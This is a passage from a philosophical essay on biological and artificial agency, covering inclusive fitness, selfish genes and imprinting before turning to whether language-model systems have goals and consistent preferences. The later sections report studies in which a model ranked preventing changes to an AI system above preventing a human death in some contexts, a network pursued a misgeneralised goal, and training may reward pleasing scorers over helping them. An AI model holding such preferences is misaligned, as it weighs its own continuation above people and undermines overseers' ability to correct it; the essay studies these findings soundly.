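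Another way is to change how the agent reasons. It could treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do, compare 1.25 with 0.75, and help. Sober recognised this possibility and limited his conclusion to agents who always choose the option that is better whatever happens. Decision theorists disagree about whether rational agents should always choose this way.

Both replies work for this game, but they make the heuristic less useful. A biologist has to know how the animals come to meet before deciding which goal or style of reasoning to attribute to them, and a biologist who knows that can calculate, without the heuristic, whether helping will spread.

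### Is inclusive fitness really maximised?

The simple derivation of Hamilton's rule treats b and c as fixed amounts. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes several versions of the rule, including a special version that needs restrictive assumptions and a general version that is always true. In the general version, b and c are statistics calculated from the whole population, so they can change as helpers become more common. Biologists still disagree about how to interpret this generality. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) argues that there are many such rules, one for each way fitness can depend on behaviour, and that the simpler rules are special cases of the more complex ones.

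A rule that correctly predicts whether a gene will spread need not describe a goal that organisms seem to pursue. In *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) looked for such a goal in simple games between relatives. One candidate was an animal's own payoff plus r times its partner's payoff. They found that animals at equilibrium do not always maximise this quantity.

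A change to the helping game shows how this can happen. Suppose that two full siblings who both help get in each other's way, so that each ends up with 1.2 instead of 2. If every animal is born either a helper or a non-helper, selection stops when a quarter of them are helpers, because both types then average 0.375. But consider an animal whose partner has a one-in-four chance of helping. By helping, it would lose 1.2 on average and give its sibling 2.8. Its inclusive fitness would rise by

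0.5 × 2.8 − 1.2 = 0.2

so an animal trying to maximise inclusive fitness against such a partner would always help. Yet three-quarters of the population never do.

*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* replies that Okasha and Martens did not use Hamilton's definition, because they counted the partner's whole payoff instead of only the part that the animal caused. It adds that inclusive fitness, properly defined, is maximised if animals can also follow any probabilistic mixture of the two strategies.

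The definition makes no difference to the example, because the 0.2 already includes only what the animal causes. The second reply changes the result. If animals can inherit any probability of helping, selection leads to a probability of about 42 per cent, where an animal could not raise its inclusive fitness by helping more or less often. The heuristic therefore works in this game if animals inherit a probability of helping, but fails if they inherit a fixed role. Biologists would have to find out which is true of a given species.

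This fits Birch's wider proposal that biologists stop looking for a universal principle of maximisation and instead work out the conditions under which selection produces optimal traits. Finding a nearly optimal trait would then be evidence that those conditions held in the species' past. On this view, the claim that an organism maximises its fitness is a hypothesis about a particular trait and its history, and it may be false.

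### Consistent choices and fitness

Experiments on whether rats, pigeons or insects choose consistently test whether these animals are rational agents in the economists' sense, not whether they maximise fitness. Suppose a bird can eat a few seeds under a bush, more at the edge of a field, or the most in the middle, where hawks can easily see it. In the morning, when it is well fed, it prefers the bush to the edge and the edge to the middle. By evening it has used up its reserves and could not survive the night on the seeds under the bush, so it prefers the middle to the bush.

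No fixed scale of utility can account for these three choices, yet each may have been the best one for the bird's survival. An experimenter could remove this particular inconsistency by always testing the bird at the same level of hunger.

An animal can also choose consistently and have low fitness. An insect that always preferred to lay her eggs on car bonnets rather than in ponds would meet the economists' definition, but her eggs would die.

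### Organisms and "Mother Nature"

Biologists sometimes treat natural selection itself as the agent, and speak of "Mother Nature" choosing among organisms. The hosts of Big Biology point out that Darwin did this when he described selection as always scrutinising populations, keeping the good and eliminating the bad. Sober's imagined rational agent could stand for either the organism or selection, but the choice can change the result.

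In the sickle-cell example, selection raises mean fitness to its highest sustainable level, as a Mother Nature who cared about the population might wish, but most individuals lack the best phenotype. The original helping game has the opposite result when unrelated animals meet at random. Selection eliminates the helpers, and every animal ends up with 0 when all could have had 2. Each animal does the best it can given what the others do, but a Mother Nature who wanted the population to flourish would not have chosen this outcome.

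*Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* gives a further reason not to compare selection to goal-directed choice. Selection pushes a population uphill on the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then it does not usually take the steepest route. A chess player may sacrifice a piece to win later, but selection does not favour a harmful variant because it would be useful many generations from now. A population can therefore remain on a low peak when a higher one is nearby. So a biologist can treat a hare as trying to maximise its inclusive fitness without treating selection itself as goal-directed.

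## Genes as agents, and conflict within the organism

A biologist who treats a hare as trying to maximise its inclusive fitness assumes that all the hare's genes gain from the same behaviour. Usually they do, but some genes spread at the expense of the animal that carries them. To explain these cases, many biologists treat the gene, rather than the organism, as the agent.

### Which gene has the interest?

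Richard Dawkins made this approach famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Every organism dies, but copies of a short stretch of DNA can last for thousands of generations, so Dawkins asked what a gene is "trying" to do. Ågren and Patten (2022) point out in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* that he meant this as shorthand. We tend to find genes whose effects lead to more copies of themselves, so they look as if they had been trying to multiply.

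"Gene" can mean a token, one piece of DNA in one cell, or a type, the sequence that many tokens share. It is hard to see how a single token could have the interest. A token in a hare's leg muscle may help her escape a fox, but it will die with her, and only tokens in her eggs can reach the next generation. Dawkins described the selfish gene as all the replicas of a bit of DNA throughout the world. The evolutionary biologist David Haig (2012), in *The strategic gene*, objects that this is too broad. If the interest belonged to the whole type, a gene carried by every hare should make hares help all other hares equally, and selection does not lead to that.

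Haig himself proposes the strategic gene, a set of gene tokens that includes those that cause an effect and those of the same type that get copied more often because of it. Its size depends on which organisms meet. In a single-celled alga whose daughter cells drift apart at once, it is one token. In a fish whose larvae scatter in the sea, it is all the tokens in one fish that descend from one of the two tokens in the fertilised egg. In a litter of mice huddling for warmth, it extends across several pups, because a pup that burns fat to make heat also warms siblings that may carry the same gene.

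The strategic gene is an odd agent because its parts may be in different bodies. Gardner and Welch considered a similar definition but rejected it, arguing that a diffuse cloud of DNA is not a concrete object that can easily be a cause. They identified the selfish gene with the token instead. Haig's definition better identifies what benefits from an effect, but nobody could watch a strategic gene act as they can watch a hare run.

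### A conflict over growth

The mouse gene *Igf2* makes a protein that speeds up fetal growth. A pup inherits one copy from each parent, but in most of its tissues only the father's copy is active. Another gene, *Igf2r*, makes a receptor that removes the growth protein, and only the mother's copy is active. Genes whose activity depends on which parent they came from are called imprinted, and mammals and seed plants have a few hundred of them.

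Haig explained imprinting by working out what would benefit each copy of a gene. Suppose a pup that grows larger will have 1 more offspring, but will take so much from its mother that her other pups will have 3 fewer between them. Suppose also that half of these other pups have a different father.

1. The pup's copy of *Igf2* from its mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each of the other pups. Extra growth therefore costs that copy's carriers 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 offspring on average, which is more than the 1 gained.
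2. The copy from its father has a one-in-two chance of being in pups with the same father, and no chance of being in the rest, if the fathers are unrelated. The average is one in four, so the cost is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 gained.
3. Selection therefore favours variants of *Igf2* that promote this growth when they come from a father and hold it back when they come from a mother.

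If all the pups had the same father, the cost would be 1.5 for both copies and there would be no conflict.

This reasoning also explains why one copy falls silent. Suppose that 100 units of growth protein would be best for the father's copy and 60 for the mother's, and that each copy makes 40. The total of 80 is too low for the father's copy and too high for the mother's, so selection raises the output of fathers' copies and lowers that of mothers' copies. Output cannot fall below zero, so the process ends with the mother's copy silent and the father's making all 100. For *Igf2r* the roles are reversed, because more receptor means less growth. Ågren and Patten report that Haig's mathematical model has the same stable outcome, with one copy silent and the other active.

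A copy can be maternal in one generation and paternal in the next. When a male pup grows up and passes on the copy he got from his mother, it becomes the paternal copy in his young and is active in them. Haig therefore describes imprinting as a conditional strategy, in which the same gene has different effects depending on which parent it came from.

When experimenters disabled the copy of *Igf2* inherited from the father, pups weighed about 60 per cent of normal at birth. When they disabled the copy of *Igf2r* inherited from the mother, pups were about 30 per cent heavier than normal and usually died around the time of birth. The genes therefore have opposite effects, but a body can contain opposing controls without any conflict, as when insulin and glucagon regulate blood sugar. Better evidence for Haig's explanation is that it predicts which parent's copy of an imprinted gene will be active,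 and Ågren and Patten judge that the data largely fit this prediction.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha holds that we can treat something as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its parts work towards one goal. The growing pup fails this condition. Its average relatedness to the other pups is 0.375, and 0.375 × 3 is 1.125, so a pup that maximised its inclusive fitness would forgo the extra growth. The father's copy of *Igf2* promotes that growth anyway. A biologist who treated the pup as a single agent could not explain why one of its genes makes a growth protein while another removes it.

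Other conflicts involve meiotic drive, in which a gene variant disrupts the formation of eggs or sperm so that more than half of them carry it.

Given so many opportunities for conflict, it is puzzling that organisms are so unified. Dawkins called this the paradox of the organism. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, offer a solution based on mathematical models. A selfish gene that harms the organism also harms the other genes in it, so a variant of any of those genes that suppresses the selfish one will tend to spread. The greater the harm, the more likely suppression is and the faster it spreads. Selection also tends to make selfish genes more harmful, which makes them more likely to be suppressed. Scott and West conclude that even where the potential for conflict is considerable, conflict will often have a negligible effect on the organism.

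These models predict what should happen but don't measure how often real conflicts are contained. A conflict can also continue even when its effect is negligible. A mouse pup of normal size looks like the product of a single plan, but disabling *Igf2r* reveals the conflict over its growth. Still, the conflict is limited to certain traits. Both parents' copies of a gene benefit when a mouse escapes from a fox, so a biologist can safely treat the mouse as one agent when explaining its escape, but not when explaining its growth in the womb.

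### "No selves in the DNA"

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the idea of selfish genes. She wrote that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous", because only a self can have self-interest and "there are no selves in the DNA". She accepted that Dawkins sometimes called his language metaphorical, but thought that he relied on its literal meaning to draw conclusions about human psychology. She also argued that genes depend on one another too much to be independent competitors.

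Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, answered that biologists define selfishness by its effects, not its motives. Something is selfish if it improves its own chances of survival and lowers another's, and altruistic if it does the opposite. An oak would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less. He also denied that a gene must produce a trait alone. Changing one word of a recipe can change the whole cake, although no crumb corresponds to that word. Likewise, a genetic difference that changes a trait is enough for selection.

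In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for losing her temper but kept her main objections. She argued that a technical definition should keep part of a word's normal meaning, and that "selfish" normally refers to motives. Dawkins had pointed out that physicists speak of particles with "charm". She replied that nobody could misread the physicists, whereas most of what Dawkins wrote about selfishness also makes sense if the word is given its everyday meaning, so "self-replicating" would have been safer.

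Dawkins's definition answers the charge of talking nonsense, and Midgley is right that he chose a misleading word. But if selfishness is only a matter of effects, as he defines it, calling a gene selfish gives no reason to think it literally has aims.

### Does thinking about genes this way mislead biologists?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith worries instead that people who start to think of genes as little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. He borrows Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), which collects reviews of his book and his replies, includes an example he takes from Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli.

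Some microbes carry a gene variant A and others a variant B. Each variant makes its carrier produce a chemical that lowers the carrier's fitness by 1 unit and raises a neighbour's by 3. No microbe carries both, because the combination is lethal. A-carriers always live beside B-carriers, and microbes with neither variant live beside one another. Each producer therefore has a net gain of 2, the others gain nothing, and both variants spread. A spreads even though A-carriers never help other A-carriers, which contradicts the view that altruism must benefit copies of the gene responsible. Godfrey-Smith argues that calling A and B partners adds nothing to the fact that producers live beside producers.

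Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no real cases of biologists led astray by such thinking. Ågren and Patten describe one that comes close, in which treating a gene as an agent showed what would benefit it but not what would evolve. Female mammals have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females. A gene on it therefore seems to "want" whatever helps females, even at males' expense. But in 2019 Patten found in a mathematical model that variants spread more easily if they help males. That result depended on assuming that a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two. Without this assumption, variants that help females can have the advantage.

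Mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, have their own genes. These genes usually pass only through mothers, which can bring them into conflict with the genes in the nucleus. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, also usually come from one parent, so we would expect similar conflicts over them, but these seem to be extremely rare.

Ågren and Patten conclude that biologists should keep asking what they would do if they were a gene, provided they then check the answer with a mathematical model. They call this "licensed anthropomorphizing". This policy is sensible because the method succeeded with imprinting but needed correcting with the X chromosome. Godfrey-Smith accepts that nobody can object in principle to a heuristic that gets good results, but he wants it thoroughly compared with the alternatives.

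### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether something could have a goal from the question of whether it is useful to explain it in terms of one, since the two are easy to confuse. To answer the first, they ask whether the thing would maintain itself and reproduce if moved elsewhere in its normal environment, a test that honeybee colonies pass.

| What is moved | What would happen | Candidate for having a goal? |
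|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell would not copy it unless it rejoined a chromosome in the right way | No |
| Human chromosome | The cell could copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only within the nucleus, in a limited sense |
| Retrotransposon that encodes its own copying proteins | It could make copies of itself elsewhere in the cell's DNA | Yes, within the cell |
| Retrotransposon that does not | It could do so only if others supplied the proteins | Only when they do |
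| Cell | Many kinds survive for a time and some divide, but long motor neurons would die | Often |
| Tissue or organ | It would usually die unless surgeons reconnected it | Rarely |
| Animal, plant or fungus | It would usually live and reproduce | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | It would carry on, as hives do when beekeepers move them | Yes |

A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that spreads by being copied into RNA and then back into DNA at a new place in the genome. Unlike an ordinary gene, it passes the test, because it does not need to be in one particular position.

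Something that passes the test is only a candidate for agency. Bourrat and Barron do not try to decide whether a bacterium or a cheetah represents a goal. They consider only survival and reproduction as goals, and assume that mechanisms could in principle explain everything a candidate does. They also concede that choosing a thing's normal environment is partly arbitrary. For instance, organoids, which are small laboratory-grown imitations of organs, can live in a dish, but they still fail the test, according to Bourrat and Barron, because an organoid placed at random in the laboratory would die.

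A worker honeybee moved far from her hive would not found a new colony and would probably soon die, so by this test she looks like a poor candidate for agency, even though she searches for flowers as flexibly as many solitary insects do. The test seems better at identifying self-sufficiency than the pursuit of goals.

The usefulness of a goal-based explanation does not depend on whether the thing being explained passes the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation, although a heart on its own fails. Biologists can explain how a bacterium switches its genes on and off without mentioning goals, even though the bacterium passes. The goal-based explanation that worker bees exist to serve their queen misled biologists by obscuring how much the workers collectively control her.

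### What follows for organisms

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* finds it curious that biologists excuse talk of goals as a metaphor when it is about genes but try to eliminate it when it is about organisms. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but the comparison can also be used against the thesis that organisms are agents:

1. Treating genes as agents has helped biologists to explain and predict things, such as which parent's copy of a gene is active.
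2. Genes do not literally have goals.
3. Treating something as an agent can therefore be useful even if it is not one.
4. So the usefulness of treating organisms as agents does not by itself show that they are agents.

One could avoid this conclusion by accepting that genes are agents, perhaps because their strategies are real patterns in Dennett's sense. But then agency would no longer distinguish organisms from their parts, which many defenders of the thesis want it to do. Unity of purpose would not restore the distinction, because the tokens of a strategic gene share an interest by definition, which gives the gene more unity of purpose than a mouse has.

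Another way out is to deny that treating genes as agents works. The X chromosome and the microbes show that it can fail, but imprinting is a clear success. Critics who dismiss that success because population genetics can explain imprinting without treating genes as agents would also have to dismiss much of the case for treating organisms as agents, since Grafen's version of that heuristic also rests on population genetics.

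Organisms usually pass Bourrat and Barron's test and ordinary genes do not, so talk of goals might be literal for a hare and shorthand for *Igf2*. This position is consistent, but it gives up the argument that organisms are agents because it is useful to call them agents. It relies instead on the hare's ability to maintain itself. Retrotransposons also pass the test, and few people would say that they literally want to multiply.

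The best reply is that the heuristic has two uses. When biologists use it to explain why a trait evolved, genes and organisms are in the same position, because selection among ancestors did the "choosing" in both cases. But people also use it to predict what an animal will do next, and genes offer no good parallel to that. The hare may change course within seconds if someone moves the thicket. But if someone blocks the growth protein, the father's copy of *Igf2* has no other way to make the pup grow, and a new "strategy" can appear only if a different variant spreads over many generations.

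## Whether trained neural networks are agents

Some computer programs, like hares and unlike genes, can quickly find another way to a goal. If a program built on a large language model is asked to fix a software bug and its first attempt fails, it can read the error message and try something else, although nobody wrote out those steps in advance. Such a program is not alive and has no ancestors. It therefore fits some ideas about agency but not others, although in animals these nearly always go together.

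### How training works

At the core of such a program is a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations. Numbers called weights, often billions of them, set how much the result of one calculation affects the next. The weights start out random. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and works out how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight w:

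new w = w − η × (change in error per unit change in w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict the next word or part of a word. After a vast number of these steps, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The rewards are scores that people or other programs give the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

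### Weights, running system or character

People who ask whether "the model" is an agent may mean the weights, the running system or the character. The weights are a file of numbers that can serve many conversations at once. The running system combines the network in operation with the program that feeds it text, and often with tools such as a web browser and a memory for notes. The character is the personality expressed in the system's writing, such as that of a helpful assistant. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes the view that a language model contains billions of possible characters and no single stable identity. It also cites evidence that a character can persist through a conversation and correspond to stable patterns inside the network.

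The running system is a minimal agent, because when it issues a command, the immediate cause is a calculation inside it, just as the immediate cause of the lever press is inside Dretske's rat. The weights alone don't qualify, since a file on a disk does nothing. Whether the running system qualifies depends a little on what counts as part of it. A language model's network only assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate routine picks one. Someone who leaves that routine out will say that the network never chooses a word.

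The running system is also an intelligent agent in the computer scientists' sense, because it takes in information and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats and plants meet this definition too.

The character a system writes as is harder to classify. Unlike Hamlet, who does nothing outside the play, it can affect what happens in the world. A system writing as a cautious assistant might check a file before deleting it, while the same system writing as a reckless one might not. The system still does the deleting, so it seems best to think of the character as something like an animal's temperament, a feature of how the agent behaves rather than another agent.

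### Keeping to a goal

The criteria for minimal and intelligent agency are easy to meet, so researchers have looked for more demanding ones. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses: that a system is a device, described by how its outputs depend on its inputs, or that it is an agent, described by what it optimises. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability of each hypothesis from the system's behaviour. This is a precise way to choose between the stances, but it cannot show that a system is literally an agent, because it only compares how well two descriptions fit.

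*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose someone swaps a thermostat's wires, so that its signal for "heat" turns on the cooler. The thermostat will keep sending that signal while the room freezes. A language model controlling the same equipment might notice the falling temperature and send the opposite signal. The two systems differ regardless of who describes them, so this test comes closer to detecting literal agency. But its result depends on which variables one includes. If the system includes the thermostat's engineers, it will adapt too, because they will rewire the thermostat.

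Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate goal-directedness from ability, since a weak chess player who loses may be trying as hard as a strong one who wins. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (A − B) / (C − B)

where A is how well the model does, B is how well it would do by acting at random, and C is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. The formula has the same shape as Lee and McShea's for persistence, with the model's own best replacing perfection.

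One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and measurements were typically off by about a tenth, but the model could measure any number of times. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average and the tallest pair makes one of 17. A model that could measure well enough to reach 17 but averaged 16 would score 0.5, because it achieved half the possible gain over a random pair. To estimate how tall a tower a model could build, Everitt and colleagues tested measuring and other skills separately, then simulated a model that used them fully.

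Researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

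Another task tested persistence more directly. The program replaced a fifth of the model's moves with random ones and often interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did almost as well as their abilities allowed. By Nagel's standard, at least some running systems are persistent, within limits.

Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be consistently pursuing that goal instead. A high score also doesn't show that a system is literally an agent. A working thermostat uses its full capacity to hold the temperature, so it would score close to 1.

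### Looking for goals inside a model

Okasha suggested looking inside a system when its behaviour leaves its goal uncertain. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model had to move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to how well the model did, which is evidence of plasticity in Nagel's sense.

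In some grids, GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always fetched the key. When the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment resembles Dickinson's test of whether a rat is acting only from habit, and GPT-OSS-20B passed in most runs by leaving the useless key alone.

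The experimenters then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This second network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. One would expect this if the model were acting on an imprecise picture of its surroundings.

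However, a representation of where the goal is resembles a belief more than a desire, and it is not clear that the model uses it. When the experimenters altered activity in one layer at a time, the model's moves did not change. They changed only when the experimenters altered every layer at once, either where the model was reading the grid or just before it answered. Altering every layer at those points is not very different from showing the model another grid or replacing its answer.

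An intentional agent's beliefs and desires must cause its behavior, and it remains undecided whether GPT-OSS-20B meets this condition. Experiments that test for such causes could in principle distinguish a system that is literally an agent from one that is merely useful to treat as an agent, at least for those who agree with Fodor that the difference lies in a system's inner states. A language model's own statements about what it wants are much weaker evidence, because it learned to write from people, who often describe their wants.

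### Consistent preferences

A system is a rational agent in the economists' sense if its preferences are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

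Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which describes how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has one of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

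Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Ajayi and colleagues object that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, whereas real values should carry over to new ones. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, this held for an average of only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Letting GPT-5.4 models reason before they answered made them much more consistent.

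This test is very strict, because a model could fail by giving one contrary answer in the 20 times the experimenters asked about each pairing. The models' choices mostly shifted in the right direction as the outcomes improved, so the result shows that the models have rough preferences rather than none.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found a more serious problem, which is that some of a model's preferences change with the task it is doing. They had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two of these contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47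 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no writing task.

A model writing a Reddit post may be expressing the preferences it predicts a Reddit user would have, as a novelist does for a character. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what its user expects. If the change is in the character, the preferences may belong to the character rather than to the weights that all the characters share.

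*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a paper from September 2026, develops a related idea. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that apparent inconsistency can come from combining several consistent rankings. For example, suppose that a model answers from each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
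- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A trained network might use three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Its overall preferences form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

The question format may also distort the answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a model to choose between two options makes its answers highly sensitive to framing. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that surveys of models' cultural values often lack systematic robustness checks.

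In a fixed context, then, a large language model comes fairly close to being a rational agent, but it is much less consistent from one context to another. The hungry bird's choices also changed with its circumstances, but they all served its survival, whereas nobody has identified a single aim that would explain the changes in the models' choices. Even perfect consistency would not show that a model literally wants anything, just as it did not show this for the butterfly. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. That is a step towards finding inner preferences, but information can be present in a network without guiding what it does.

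### Does training give a network its goals?

DiFrisco and Gawne tie the goals of mindless organisms to what natural selection favoured. Neural networks did not evolve by natural selection, but training might play the same role. For example, a network may contain a pattern of weights that closes brackets correctly in computer code. That pattern exists because similar patterns reduced the network's error earlier in training. This fits Wright's formula, so closing brackets is the pattern's function in a sense very close to the selected-effect one.

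Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce, whereas ordinary training repeatedly alters one network and calculates which way to change each weight. Training is more like an animal's learning than like evolution. This difference does not rule out goals, because a rat can acquire the goal of pressing a lever by learning. Training still resembles selection closely enough to explain what a network's parts are for.

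A network's training history does not always settle what its goal is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the end. Reaching the end had always coincided with the reward in training, so the network's history fits either goal. One could say that it was seeking the coin and failed, like the insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, or that it was seeking the end of the level and succeeded. Language models present the same difficulty, because an answer that helps a person and an answer that merely pleases the person scoring it will often earn the same reward.

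### Must an agent keep itself in existence?

A language model lacks autonomy in the sense of closure of constraints, because it does not make its chips, generate its electricity or repair its memory. The theoretical biologist Johannes Jaeger considers this enough to show that it is not an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms can set their own goals, beginning with staying alive, because they manufacture themselves. An algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". He accepts that an algorithm can have a purpose and even select among tasks, but only on behalf of the people who made or use it.

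Jaeger adds that a cell, unlike a computer, does not keep its software separate from its hardware. The enzymes that read a cell's DNA are themselves made by reading it, and they work only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. He accepts that a computer can simulate this kind of circle, but doubts that the simulation would be alive or capture everything an organism can do.

He also argued that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguity or badly defined problems. This claim looks weaker now that language models explain puns and turn vague requests into working programs. His argument about goals does not depend on it, because a system could be very capable and still have no goals of its own.

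Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein reach the same conclusion in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* They hold that only cells have minimal agency. They require more of an agent than Okasha does, since it must both maintain itself and change its surroundings for its own benefit. They think that when a machine seems to act, the agency belongs to the people who created it. They ask who would judge whether a machine's action had succeeded, since if its engineers would, the standard of success would be theirs.

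The weak point in these arguments is the idea that a goal from outside cannot be a system's own. People train dogs to herd sheep, but the dog still does the herding. A hare did not choose to fear foxes either. Jaeger could reply that dogs and hares are agents already because they keep themselves alive, and that natural selection has no purposes to impose. But then self-maintenance, not where the goal came from, separates animals from machines.

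Other philosophers do not require agents to maintain themselves. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks that those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), treats agency as a profile of several dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and the ability to affect the world directly. A system can rank high on one and low on another, and none of these dimensions requires it to make its own parts. Levin and Resnik state that an agent need not be alive, and list computer programs, robots and corporations as possible agents. For them, a significant agent takes measurements, compares them with a target and tries to reduce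 the difference.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, divides approaches to the subject into architectural ones, based on how a system works inside, and behavioural ones, based on whether it looks like an agent. This division does not fully capture the disagreement between these writers, because Butlin cares about internal organisation as much as Jaeger does. He asks how a system learns and whether it looks ahead. The two sides could agree on every fact about today's networks and still differ on one premise, that a goal belongs to a system only if the system keeps itself in existence and its goals grow out of that activity.

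No experiment on a language model can test this premise, because it concerns what makes a goal a system's own. It has the advantage of excluding thermostats, which Levin and Resnik have to accept as very simple agents. But it is hard to reconcile with actions that don't benefit the organism performing them, such as the worker bee's fatal sting. Jaeger mentions such sacrifices as exceptions and explains most of them by inclusive fitness. If a bee can have a goal that destroys her, the link between goals and self-maintenance must be indirect, and defenders of the premise need to explain why an indirect link matters so much.

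### Is there a fact of the matter?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They focus on a 2024 measure of how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising for a given goal. In their examples, a mouse may be looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so one cannot tell from the mouse's movements whether it is searching or wandering. If there is cheese, its goal might be this piece, any cheese or an end to hunger. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

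These problems make measurement difficult, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure. Removing the cheese makes one test uninformative, but an experimenter can put the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that allowing for a system's abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could remove some of the problems. Uncertainty about which goal the mouse has is harder to remove, as it was for the thermostat.

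Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' account, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that one can decide whether a system meets each condition only after making a choice that the system itself does not settle:

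- To identify the system, one has to decide where it ends. With a neural network, one could include every layer and the generator of random numbers, or only the last few layers.
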